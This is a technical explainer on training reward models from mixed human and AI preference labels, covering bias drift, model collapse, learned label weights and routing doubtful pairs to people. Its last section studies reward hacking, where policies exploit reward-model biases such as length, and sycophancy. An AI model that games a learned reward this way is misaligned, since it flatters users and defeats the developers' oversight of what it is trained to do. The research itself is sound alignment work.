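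Confidence thresholds remove a model's low-confidence errors, but a biased model can also make errors with high confidence. Suppose a reward model has learned to add 1 point for every 100 extra words. A confidence of 99% requires a score difference of 4.6 points, so a pair of otherwise equal answers passes the threshold, with the longer one labelled as better, whenever that answer has at least 460 extra words, even if all of them are padding. A pair of equally long answers that differ in honesty may not pass. The threshold therefore favours the pairs on which the bias is strongest, and training on them reinforces it.

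Requiring several reward models to agree helps when they have too little data and their predictions differ, but not when they all learned the same preference for length from the same labels. People could discover this bias by judging a random sample of the accepted pairs.

A systematic error can be harmless if it is small. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, took 50,000 steps from a randomly acting robot and gave each one the lowest possible reward. These labels were only slightly too low, because random behaviour rarely achieves anything. Training on them before collecting preferences significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 tests with programmed teachers and never significantly harmed it. It also helped in a study with 16 people.

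Studies like that one are uncommon. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 papers on preference learning and found that fewer than half tested their methods on people other than the authors.

### Replacing the trainer partway through

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested a simulated trainer with 50 people. For ten minutes, each person watched an agent play a game and moved a mouse pointer to rate its behaviour continuously. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to predict the rating from the situation and the agent's action. The network then replaced the person for another ten minutes. The agent's reward was the rating plus the game's programmed reward.

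In a bowling game, this did only slightly better than reinforcement learning alone. In two harder games, finding treasure in a maze and chasing an opponent, the success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher.

The experiment doesn't show how much the simulated trainer contributed. The researchers checked its ratings by looking at examples from games it had not trained on, but reported no comparison in which human feedback stopped after ten minutes and no simulated feedback replaced it. The programmed reward also continued throughout, so the agent could have kept improving even if the simulated ratings were poor.

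The network also learned from only ten minutes of ratings. The researchers point out that the agent's behaviour changes as it improves, and that people's standards change too. A simulated trainer that stops receiving human ratings can't adapt to either change.

### How errors build up over repeated rounds

Repeating the process creates a further problem, because each reward model can pass its errors on to the next. Suppose the current model's scores are too high by a bias $b$. In each round it labels new data, which adds another error $d$ in the same direction. The next model learns from these labels and from human labels with an effective weight of $w$. If the human labels are unbiased, the new bias is

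$$b' = (1-w)(b+d)$$

The bias stops changing when $b' = b$. Substituting and solving gives $wb = (1-w)d$, so it settles at

$$b^* = \frac{(1-w)\,d}{w}$$

The table shows the bias when $d$ is 0.02 and the starting bias is zero. The bias is again measured in standard deviations of one person's scores.

| Weight on human labels | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.060 | 0.20 | Grows without limit |
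| 1% | 0.059 | 0.19 | 1.98 |
| 10% | 0.049 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Pooled training would give the chatbot team's 5,000 human labels a weight of about 1%, which is hardly better than giving them no weight for the first ten rounds. Keeping the bias below a chosen limit $L$ requires giving the human labels a weight of at least $d/(L+d)$, which is 29% for a limit of 0.05.

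A three-round experiment can't show much about the long run. After three rounds, a weight of 10% and a weight of zero give similar results, although only the process with the 10% weight will level off.

The derivation's most important assumption is that the human labels are right on average. If they have a bias $h$, the final bias is

$$h + \frac{(1-w)\,d}{w}$$

Giving human labels more weight reduces the drift, but all of $h$ remains.

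The human labels must also be new and cover the current behaviour. If the team reuses the same 100 labels in every round and their average is 0.1 too high, that 0.1 acts like $h$ and never averages out. Old labels also can't correct a mistake about a kind of answer the chatbot has only recently started to write. For that kind of answer, the weight on human labels is effectively zero, whatever the training settings.

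The formula also assumes that $d$ has the same size and direction in every round. Errors that vary randomly around zero partly cancel. With a standard deviation of 0.02 per round and a human weight of 10%, the typical accumulated error would be about 0.04 instead of 0.18. With no human labels, it would grow to only about 0.2 after 100 rounds, compared with 2 for a constant error.

### What research on model collapse adds

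The best-known work on this kind of feedback loop concerns models that generate text or images. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained generative models on the output of earlier ones. *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)* (Borji, 2024) describes how errors compounded until performance degraded, which is known as *model collapse*. The rarest material disappeared from the output, according to the summary in *Technohybridism* (2026). The simplest version of this loop fits a bell curve to some data, draws samples from it, fits a new curve to those samples and repeats. Eventually the curve's width shrinks to zero.

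In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original real data and added each round's synthetic data to it. This kept error below a fixed limit in the simple statistical models they analysed, however many rounds followed, and prevented collapse in their experiments with language and image models. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work arguing that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training.

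Keeping old data gives less protection against a constant bias than against random error. Suppose a team starts with one batch of human labels and adds an equally large batch of predicted labels in each round. If every new batch adds an error of 0.02, the bias is 0.04 after ten rounds and 0.08 after 100. Replacing the data each round would instead give a bias of 0.2 and 2. The bias still grows slowly when old data is kept, because the human share of the data shrinks with each round.

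He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, calculated the best fixed weight when new real data arrives in every round and the old data is no longer available. If $k$ is the number of new real examples divided by the number of synthetic ones, the best weight on the real data is

$$w^* = \frac{\sqrt{k^2+4k}-k}{2}$$

With equal amounts, this is 61.8%, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. With the chatbot team's ratio of 1 to 100, it is 9.5%, and pooled training would give about five times as much error as this weighting. The formula holds for estimating an average and, with enough data, for several other statistical models, including logistic regression, the method behind the Bradley-Terry model.

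*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) studies models that have more parameters than data points and are trained on equal amounts of real and synthetic labels. In every case it covers, the real labels should again get at least half the weight.

A team can't simply copy these weights for preference labels, because the calculation by He, Xu and Cheng includes only random error. Suppose the team collects 5,000 new human labels per round, and the 500,000 predicted labels add a constant error of 0.02 each round. A weight of 9.5% on the human labels would then leave a bias of 0.19. Adding the square of this bias to the formula raises the best weight from 9.5% to about 81%. A team that keeps its old human labels would also do better than the formula predicts, since the formula assumes that real data is used for only one round.

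*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) analyzes mixing real and synthetic data in a single round and concludes that the best weight on the synthetic data is close to zero, and that weighting does not prevent collapse. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, found that a well-chosen mixture did better than either source alone.

Preference labels also differ from generated text because a reward model can give varied scores and still be wrong, whereas a text generator collapses by losing variety. Labeling real answers with a reward model doesn't make the answers themselves worse, but answers may get worse in the next round, once a policy trained on the model's scores starts writing them.

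Reward models can, however, lose minority views. Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% prefer another. Theories of this kind usually assume that synthetic labels are drawn at random from the model's predictions, which would preserve the split. SURF and LEASE instead record the more likely choice as certain. Their thresholds would exclude this pair if the model predicted the split accurately, but a 99% prediction is still recorded as 100%. If the model overstates agreement, a pair with a real 70% split can also pass the threshold and be recorded as unanimous.

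### Repeated rounds with language reward models

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested three rounds of self-training on language reward models. In each round, the model labelled a large pool of answer pairs and was then trained on the original labelled data plus the new labels that had at least 80% confidence. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons in four categories, one of which is "Chat Hard".

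| Model and test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, average | 68.8% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| Llama3-8B, Chat Hard | 40.8% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-2B, average | 52.4% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-2B, Chat Hard | 36.0% | 37.1% | 37.1% | 35.7% | 37.5% |
| PairRM, average | 58.0% | 68.7% | 69.0% | 70.1% | – |
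| PairRM, Chat Hard | 53.3% | 43.2% | 38.4% | 43.0% | – |

Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, started with a sixteenth of the labels and made up most of the difference from full labelling. The smaller Gemma-2B started with a quarter. PairRM, which is smaller still, was already a reward model and received none of the original labels in this experiment. Its average rose by 12 points, but its Chat Hard accuracy fell by 10.

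The researchers explain that the ordinary chat category favours long answers and Chat Hard favours simple ones, so a small model that improves on one can get worse on the other. An average score can therefore hide a growing bias. Gemma-2B's low Chat Hard score came from the original labels. It scored 50%, the same as guessing, before any preference training. Training on the original labels lowered this to 36%, and the predicted labels left it unchanged.

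Some of the "original labels" also came from a model, since UltraFeedback, one of the eight datasets in the mix, contains judgements by GPT-4. The experiment is good evidence that a reward model can extend a small set of labels, but weaker evidence that the model stays close to human judgement.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used predicted labels to learn the preferences of individual people. Its method gives the person's own comparisons a loss weight of $\alpha$ and the predicted labels a weight of $1-\alpha$. It labels single answers as good or bad for that person, so scores must be comparable across questions. Comparisons fix only the difference between two scores, so one question's answers might score 101 and 100 and another's 1 and 0. A rejected answer to the first question would then look far better than a preferred answer to the second. The method therefore trains the two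 scores in each labelled pair to average zero.

It also uses only the person's own labels to work out how a score translates into a probability of approval. This can correct a reward model that is overconfident in general, but not one that is overconfident about a kind of answer the person never judged. Each round starts with a newly initialised reward model, but the predicted labels can still carry errors from one round to the next.

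With 25 labelled comparisons per person, the method correctly predicted 83.0% of real users' held-out choices between chatbot answers. The best alternative, which had the same scoring-layer design but used no predicted labels, got 81.3% right. For new users with 12 comparisons each, the figures were 81.0% and 78.4%. The gains are modest, but the labels and the test data both came from real people.

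More rounds of training on model output can undo early gains. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, *Spend Wisely* (2025) repeatedly trained a language model on its own solutions after a reward model had filtered them. With the same amount of data in each round, performance rose at first and then fell. Increasing the amount each round gave steadier improvement, though very long training still caused some decline. *GRAM-R²* (2025) identifies the spread of errors from predicted labels as a main difficulty in training reward models on them, and filters out unreliable labels to limit it. Lambert associates model collapse in practice mostly with training on unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and reports that mixing in human data and filtering for quality largely prevent it.

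Developers of large reward models have relabelled lower-quality data and then finished training on better data. For the reward model described in *Command A* (2025), the company Cohere used a group of reward models to relabel about 4 million lower-quality examples, then trained on them once. It then trained on about 350,000 high-quality examples, with a peak learning rate about 13 times lower. If a model-derived label in the high-quality set conflicted with a human one, Cohere moved the example to the earlier stage. Training twice on the same data had caused a catastrophic drop in performance, which Cohere attributes to memorisation.

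*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) comes closer to supplying the new, informative human labels that the drift formula requires. Over eight rounds, its developers trained a reward model on labels from separate language models and tested it against labels that people had checked. They then searched for new examples similar to those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about, and sent them for fresh labelling. This directs human effort to the current model's known weaknesses. The method can still miss a confident error if nothing like it appears among the human-checked examples, so some of the human labels should go to pairs chosen at random.

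## What experiments on mixed human and AI preference labels found

Developers have been replacing human labels with model labels since 2022. Mahan, Phung and colleagues report in *Generative Reward Models* (2024) that AI judgements of harmlessness worked at least as well as human ones in Bai and colleagues' 2022 system. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues compared models trained on equal numbers of human and synthetic examples. In 2024, the West-of-N method made new training pairs by having a reward model pick the best and worst of several answers. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a chatbot whose alignment data was more than 98% synthetic. A reward model trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples helped to filter and rank that data, so human judgement influenced far more of the training than the remaining 2%.

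Two studies from late 2026 directly tested mixtures of human and synthetic data, and their results seem to conflict. A mixture beat either source alone in one study, but mixtures almost never did in the other.

### Learning a weight for every label

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give each training label its own loss weight and learn the weights from a small *target set* of trusted labels. The reward model trains on the weighted loss

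$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

where $\ell(z_i;\theta)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on label $z_i$. The best weights are the ones that leave the trained model with the lowest loss on the target set. Trying out combinations is hopeless with 155,000 labels, so the method adjusts all the weights gradually:

1. Give every label a weight of 1, which is pooled training.
2. Train the reward model on the weighted labels for part of a run, often a tenth of it.
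3. Measure the reward model's loss on the target set.
4. For each label, calculate whether a slightly higher weight would have raised or lowered that loss.
5. Raise the weights that would have lowered it, reduce the others (but never below zero), and train the next part.
6. At the end of the run, start again with a fresh reward model and keep the weights.

Step 4 is the difficult one. If each part were a single SGD step, the answer would be

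$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{target}}}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{target}} \cdot \nabla \ell_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A label helps if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers the target loss. Suppose one parameter controls how much the reward model favours long answers, and increasing it would raise the target loss at a rate of 0.3. A model label that picked a padded answer has a gradient of −0.5, so training on it increases the parameter. At a learning rate of 0.1, the derivative is +0.015. More weight on this label would make the target loss worse, so its weight falls. A model label that picked the shorter answer has a gradient of 0.5, and its weight rises.

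Driss and colleagues calculate this derivative exactly, through hundreds of training steps where necessary, to capture how a label affects later training. Adjusting the labels' weights after every step or two, as some earlier methods did, gave much worse results. In several experiments, each adjustment moved every weight by 0.1, so a label that did harm every time would reach zero after ten adjustments.

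### Adding Gemini labels to human ones

The main test of mixed sources used data from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The researchers took 45,000 human labels and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label 110,000 other pairs from the same site. Across the whole collection, Gemini's labels matched the human ones 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The target set was 3,000 human comparisons on specialised questions, and another 547 were used for testing. The reward model was small, with half a billion parameters.

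When all labels were weighted equally, the 45,000 human labels alone gave the lowest test loss, and Gemini's 110,000 labels alone did badly. Pooling the two sources, with human labels making up 29% of the total, did better than Gemini's labels alone but no better than the human labels alone.

With learned weights, Gemini's labels alone came much closer to the human ones, and the mixture gave the lowest loss of all.

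Some of this improvement could come from having 3,000 more trusted labels. Driss and colleagues tested this with a different target set, made up of comparisons on science, maths and coding. They tried adding all of these comparisons to the training data, using them all as the target set, and using 250 as the target set while training on the rest. The third option gave the lowest test loss at every budget. The chatbot team could therefore try setting aside a few hundred of its 5,000 human labels to choose the weights.

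Tuning 155,000 weights on 3,000 comparisons risks overfitting. In some runs, the first few adjustments improved the test loss and later ones made it worse. The researchers used another 100 comparisons to decide when to stop. A team that copies the method needs separate human labels for tuning the weights, deciding when to stop, and testing.

Weighting labels individually can help because bias varies from label to label, whereas the averaging formula assumes the same bias everywhere. The researchers analyse a simple case in which cheap labels are exactly right for half of all inputs and off by $\delta$ for the rest, and there are too few trusted labels to learn from directly. Training on the subset of cheap labels that gives the best results on the target set brings the error towards zero as the number of cheap labels grows. Training on all the cheap labels and then fine-tuning on the trusted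 ones leaves an error at least proportional to $\delta^2$. The proof is for linear regression and assumes a perfect search over subsets, which isn't possible in real training.

Discarding the least useful labels is a cruder form of weighting, in which every weight is either 0 or 1. On the science and coding target, the best discarding method reached a test loss of 0.619, while learned weights reached 0.578. But when a discarding method called TracIn kept only 10% of the labels, the loss rose to 1.74, far above the 0.69 that comes from guessing. The person had chosen the shorter answer in 81% of the pairs TracIn kept, compared with 40% in the full data, so the reward model may have learned to judge by length.

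Learned weights also reduced the damage from bad human data. Arena had flagged 10,000 comparisons as coming from bots or hostile users. Adding them to the human data could make pooled training worse, but learned weights restored performance in almost every case.

The weights can also be tuned on a target other than labels, such as a ranking. In another experiment, the researchers wanted a reward model's average scores to rank chatbots in the same order as human votes. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical. Across nine tests on chatbots left out of training, the median correlation was 0.83 with equal weights, 0.88 with weights tuned on labels, and 0.95 with weights tuned on the ranking. Training a reward model directly on the ranking worked worse than ordinary training. A team can therefore keep the usual loss for training and tune the weights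 on the outcome it cares about.

### Moving the weights to a larger model

Learning the weights takes several full training runs, which would require a lot of compute for a large reward model. Driss and colleagues learned them with the half-billion-parameter model, then used them unchanged to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All three did better with these weights than with equal weights.

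They also tested a rule that calculates a weight from the text of each comparison:

$$w = \log\big(1 + e^{\,a\cdot\phi + b}\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of 4,608 numbers that represents the question and both answers, and training adjusts $a$ and $b$. The rule has 4,609 adjustable numbers regardless of the number of labels, and it can weight labels added later. At every model size, a rule learned from a pool with 45,000 human labels still helped when the researchers applied it to all 155,577.

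The tests on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters used human labels plus 5,000 comparisons on science, maths and coding, so they don't show that weights for a mixture of human and Gemini labels transfer equally well. The rule also takes only text as input, so the chatbot team would have to add the source of each label if it wanted the rule to treat human and model labels differently.

### What the same money buys

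In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues compared human and synthetic data at equal cost. They estimated that a human comparison cost $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its workers. A synthetic comparison cost about 1 cent for the helpfulness task and 2 cents for summarisation. Their conclusions were the same for any assumed human price between $1.00 and $1.60.

For the synthetic data, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote the questions and both answers, taking on a random persona for each conversation. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then voted 32 times on which answer was better, and the majority decided the label. The voting accounted for about 99% of the cost.

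The researchers used each kind of data to train three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it on the comparisons with DPO. Another AI model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on 2,048 test items. The *win rate* is how often it chose the trained model's answer.

On helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. The win rate then levelled off for two of the models, while for the third, Olmo-3-7B, it fell from 0.876 to 0.794 at $1,000. Budgets of $100 to $1,000 bought only 76 to 769 human comparisons, and at that scale even the best human dataset, HelpSteer3, barely changed the models' helpfulness. With 10,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons, which cost $13,000, two of the three models beat their best result from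 synthetic data.

$1,000 buys about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness comparisons, so those two models learned more from 10,000 human comparisons than from any amount of synthetic data in the study. This fits the earlier calculation, in which unlimited biased labels are only as useful as a fixed number of human ones. Another possible explanation is that a single small generator keeps producing similar conversations.

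On summarisation, human labels never performed as well as AI labels. Qwen-2.5-7B already had some skill at the task, and small amounts of human data made it worse. Its win rate fell from 0.41 before training to 0.20 after 230 human comparisons, then rose to 0.42 after 6,000 and 0.53 after 12,000.

Human datasets also differed greatly in quality. Three to five people judged each item in HelpSteer3, and its developers kept the three judgements that agreed most (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025). Another dataset, SHP, infers preferences from Reddit comment scores, and training on it made every model worse. People can upvote a comment for being funny, so these scores are a poor measure of helpfulness.

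### Mixing by budget

Banerjee and colleagues then divided $13,000 between human and synthetic data, spending 95% to 99% of it on human comparisons. Synthetic data is so cheap that it still made up much of the mixture, as a calculation from their prices shows:

| Task and share of money spent on human data | Human comparisons | Synthetic comparisons | Human share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 95% | 9,500 | 63,700 | 13% |
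| Helpfulness, 99% | 9,900 | 12,700 | 44% |
| Summarisation, 95% | 9,500 | 33,500 | 22% |
| Summarisation, 99% | 9,900 | 6,700 | 60% |

Nearly every mixture of human and synthetic data scored lower than the better of the two sources alone, and several scored lower than both. For Llama-3.1-8B on summarisation, the mixtures scored 0.52 to 0.56, compared with 0.59 for human data alone and 0.72 for the best amount of synthetic data. Qwen-2.5-7B on helpfulness came closest to an exception. One of its two training runs slightly beat the best human-only result at two of the splits, but the average of the two runs did not.

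The summarisation result is surprising because $100 of synthetic data had been enough for most of the improvement, and every mixture contained at least $130 of it. Adding almost 10,000 human comparisons apparently undid some of what the models had learned from the synthetic data. It also changed the style of the summaries, which averaged 37 tokens (short pieces of text) after mixed training, shorter than after either synthetic training (92) or human training (213).

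These results depend on an AI judge. Two of the researchers checked it by labelling 50 comparisons for each task:

| Agreement between | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 80% | 60% |
| First person and AI judge | 72% | 78% |
| Second person and AI judge | 76% | 66% |

The judge agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other, but there were so few comparisons that each figure could be off by 11 to 14 percentage points. On summarisation, where synthetic data had its clearest advantage, the two people agreed only 60% of the time, not much above the 50% expected by chance. A high win rate on that task is therefore weak evidence of what people in general would prefer.

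### Why the mixture won in one study and lost in the other

Pooling human and synthetic data with equal weights failed to beat the better source alone in Driss and colleagues' test and in nearly all of Banerjee and colleagues' tests. Driss and colleagues found that the mixture beat the better source only when the weights were learned, which Banerjee and colleagues didn't try.

The studies also measured success differently. Driss and colleagues tested how well a reward model predicted people's choices on Arena, which gave the human training labels an advantage because they came from Arena too. Banerjee and colleagues counted how often an AI judge preferred a chatbot's answers. The judge and the model that labelled the synthetic data came from different developers, but they may still have tended to choose similar answers, which would favour the synthetic data.

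"Synthetic" also meant different things in the two studies. In one, Gemini judged real questions and answers, so replacing human labels with Gemini's changed only the judgements. In the other, the questions and answers were synthetic too, and the models imitated the preferred answers before learning from comparisons. A budget of $200 bought nearly 20,000 synthetic answers to imitate but only 153 answers from a human dataset. Much of the early advantage of synthetic data may have come from having so many more answers to imitate, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the labels.

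The studies also used very different amounts of human data. At $1.30 each, the 45,000 human labels in the Gemini experiment would cost $58,500, more than four times the largest mixed budget in the other study. The chatbot team's 5,000 labels would cost $6,500, which falls between the $1,000 budget, where human data made little difference, and the $13,000 budget, where it became competitive on helpfulness. The team therefore has reason to avoid both relying on human labels alone and pooling them at equal weight with its 500,000 model labels. Learned weights look like the best option, but neither study trained a chatbot on a weighted mixture and asked people to judge its answers.

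### Sending doubtful cases to people

A team can also choose which comparisons people label, which is called *routing*. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair of answers, then trained a reward model on those labels. For each pair, they calculated how strongly the reward model favoured the answer GPT-4o had chosen. Strong agreement usually meant that the label was right, while weak agreement or disagreement marked a label that didn't fit the general pattern.

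The method automatically reverses the labels with the strongest disagreement and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people. It then trains the next reward model on the human labels and the AI labels that looked reliable, and repeats the process. People label 4% of the pairs in each round, and each human label appears four times in the training data. In the first round, this repetition raises the human share from 4% to about 14%, before the method removes any doubtful AI labels.

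The extra weight and the removal of doubtful labels were essential. The table shows the reward model's accuracy after five rounds, starting from labels by the weaker GPT-4o mini. The first task is choosing helpful and harmless answers.

| Training data | Helpful and harmless answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels at normal weight, doubtful AI labels kept | 75.8% | 76.0% |
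| Human labels repeated four times, doubtful AI labels removed | 87.7% | 83.7% |

The human labels had almost no effect at normal weight because the uncorrected AI labels outnumbered them. Repeating each human label four times gave better results than using it once, even with doubtful AI labels removed, and better results than repeating it eight times. Xu and colleagues recommend starting with more repetition and reducing it as human labels accumulate, since heavy repetition leads to overfitting. The remaining AI labels also become more accurate with each round, so the averaging formula suggests that a human label should outweigh fewer of them.

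The method started with GPT-4o's labels and raised their accuracy on helpful and harmless answers from 74.7% to 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the full dataset. The researchers then trained chatbots on the resulting labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with the starting model. The chatbot trained with routing won 58.1% of comparisons. The win rate was 55.7% with fully human labels, 52.5% with as many human labels as routing used but on random pairs, and 49.2% with AI labels alone.

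These figures probably overstate what routing would achieve with real people, because the "human" labels were partly a model's work. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that didn't match its predictions. That changed 25% of the labels for helpful and harmless answers and 20% of those for summaries. They then used the resulting labels both as the people's answers and as the correct answers in the accuracy tests. This replaced judgements that one reward model had failed to predict with ones that were easier for the next to learn. Real people might also disagree most on the pairs that the method sends them.

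Routing, like a confidence threshold, can miss a bias that the reward model has learned from its labels. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the pairs on which the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o, but this sample is less than 0.1% of the data.

Other systems route cases differently. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) starts with a reward model trained on human preferences and sends its uncertain cases to a stronger AI judge, which saves computation but not human labelling. In *SCOPE* (2026), an AI judge gives no verdict when it is too uncertain. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), designed for labelling products in online shops, can send doubtful cases to a person, whose decision settles the case and becomes a new label.

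*DIAL* (2026) uses human labels to adjust the combined verdict of up to 21 AI judges. With all 21 judges, it did well even with few human labels. With so few labels, human comparisons alone often gave no usable estimate, because Bradley-Terry scores grow without limit when one side wins every comparison. The researchers also fixed the number of human comparisons at 60, 80 or 300, depending on the dataset, and varied the number of AI judgements. Letting the human labels change the AI verdict more freely helped most when there were few AI judgements. When there were many, the combined verdict was already precise, and a less flexible version did about as well.

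### Teaching the AI judge from human labels

Human labels can also improve an AI judge before it labels anything, most simply by serving as examples in its instructions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tested this in one round of its labelling process. Filtering the training data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar comparisons that people had already labelled added 0.9 points over AI judging alone. This required no new human labels, because the developers had already collected them for other uses.

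The benefit of human labels depended heavily on how the labellers worked. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the score by 0.4 points. Adding AI-written notes on what a good answer should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points, and a full checking procedure with search engines and AI assistants raised it to 3.2 points. The most useful human labels came from people who had considerable help from AI, though a person always made the final decision.

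A more thorough approach is to train the judge. Mahan and colleagues trained a *generative reward model*, a language model that compares two answers in writing and then gives a verdict, instead of producing only a score. They started with Llama-3.1-8B and had it write reasoning and a verdict for each labelled pair. They then used DPO to favour reasoning that led to the recorded choice over reasoning that led to the other answer.

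The trained judge was 73.9% accurate on comparisons like those in its training data, about the same as an ordinary reward model, while the untrained judge reached about 68%. On RewardBench, which contains other kinds of comparison, the trained judge scored 81.9%, the untrained one 77.8%, and a version trained to give a verdict without reasoning 78.9%. Training only on successful reasoning barely improved the judge, so the training had to include failed reasoning as well.

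The generative model's advantage on unfamiliar material was larger after training on maths, coding and logic problems. It scored 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, while an ordinary reward model trained on the same data did worse than guessing. Those questions test whether a model can recognise sound reasoning, not whether it knows what people value. The labels in the general training data came from GPT-4, so the experiment using that data doesn't directly show that the method can match human judgement.

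*LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare different ways of placing adverts in chatbot answers, then trained a judge with 8 billion parameters on those comparisons. The judge was the weakest in the study before training, but afterwards it was significantly better than leading AI models that had received instructions but no training on the human labels. It improved most when the adverts weren't marked as adverts, so it had to work out how they affected the reader's experience. Advert placement is a narrow subject, but judging it depends on people's reactions, and there is no answer that a program could check.

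## Whether more human weight prevents reward hacking

A common argument for giving human labels extra weight has four steps:

1. Model labels contain systematic errors.
2. A policy trained to score well on those labels tends to exploit the errors.
3. Human labels don't contain the same errors.
4. Human labels should therefore count for more.

The first two steps have good support. Preference models favour superficial features such as length more than people do, and Anthropic says the exploitation of such biases is a known issue in frontier models and contributes to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But giving human labels more weight prevents reward hacking only if those labels cover the behaviour that exploits the errors and people don't reward that behaviour themselves. Reward hacking can also occur without any model labels.

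### Reward hacking with correct labels

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy trains too hard against a learned reward. They couldn't afford enough human labels, so they replaced the human with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a chatbot against each small model and tracked the chatbot's gold score.

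They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks one. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, following these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the original chatbot, and $d$ measures how far the optimised chatbot has moved from it. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down.

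The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. That is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. The peak is then at $d = 2$, with a gain of 1 standard deviation of the gold scores. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so this distance corresponds to choosing from about 148 answers:

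| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

These constants are invented, but the shape of the curve is well tested. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the small reward model ranked a sponge highest, and the gold model scored it 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was a rambling description of a tornado, which the small reward model scored much higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which is a reminder that its scores are only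 a stand-in for human judgement.

The policies in this experiment overoptimised even though every label came from the judge whose opinion counted and was correct by that judge's standard. This corresponds to the chatbot team giving 100% of the weight to human labels that have no noise or bias.

The same thing happens with real people's labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split crowdworkers' comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. (This work predates the system that learned harmlessness from model labels.) They then trained a chatbot with one reward model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other one, although both had been trained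 only on people's comparisons.

Gao and colleagues separate two causes. The first is random error in the learned reward. If the true scores have variance $V$ and the errors have variance $N$, and both follow a bell curve, the expected true gain is

$$\text{gain in learned reward} \times \frac{V}{V+N}$$

With equal variances, half of any improvement is real. Random error wastes effort, but it can't make the true score fall. They attribute the fall mostly to the second cause, which is that optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers really are better across the whole training set, the reward model learns to favour length and keeps favouring it in answers far longer than any it has seen.

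Two common alternatives don't eliminate reward hacking. In Gao and colleagues' tests, penalizing the model for moving away from the original chatbot had the same effect as stopping training early, and did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the original. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score.

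### What more labels can buy

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing, whatever their size. Beyond this point, they found that more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation.

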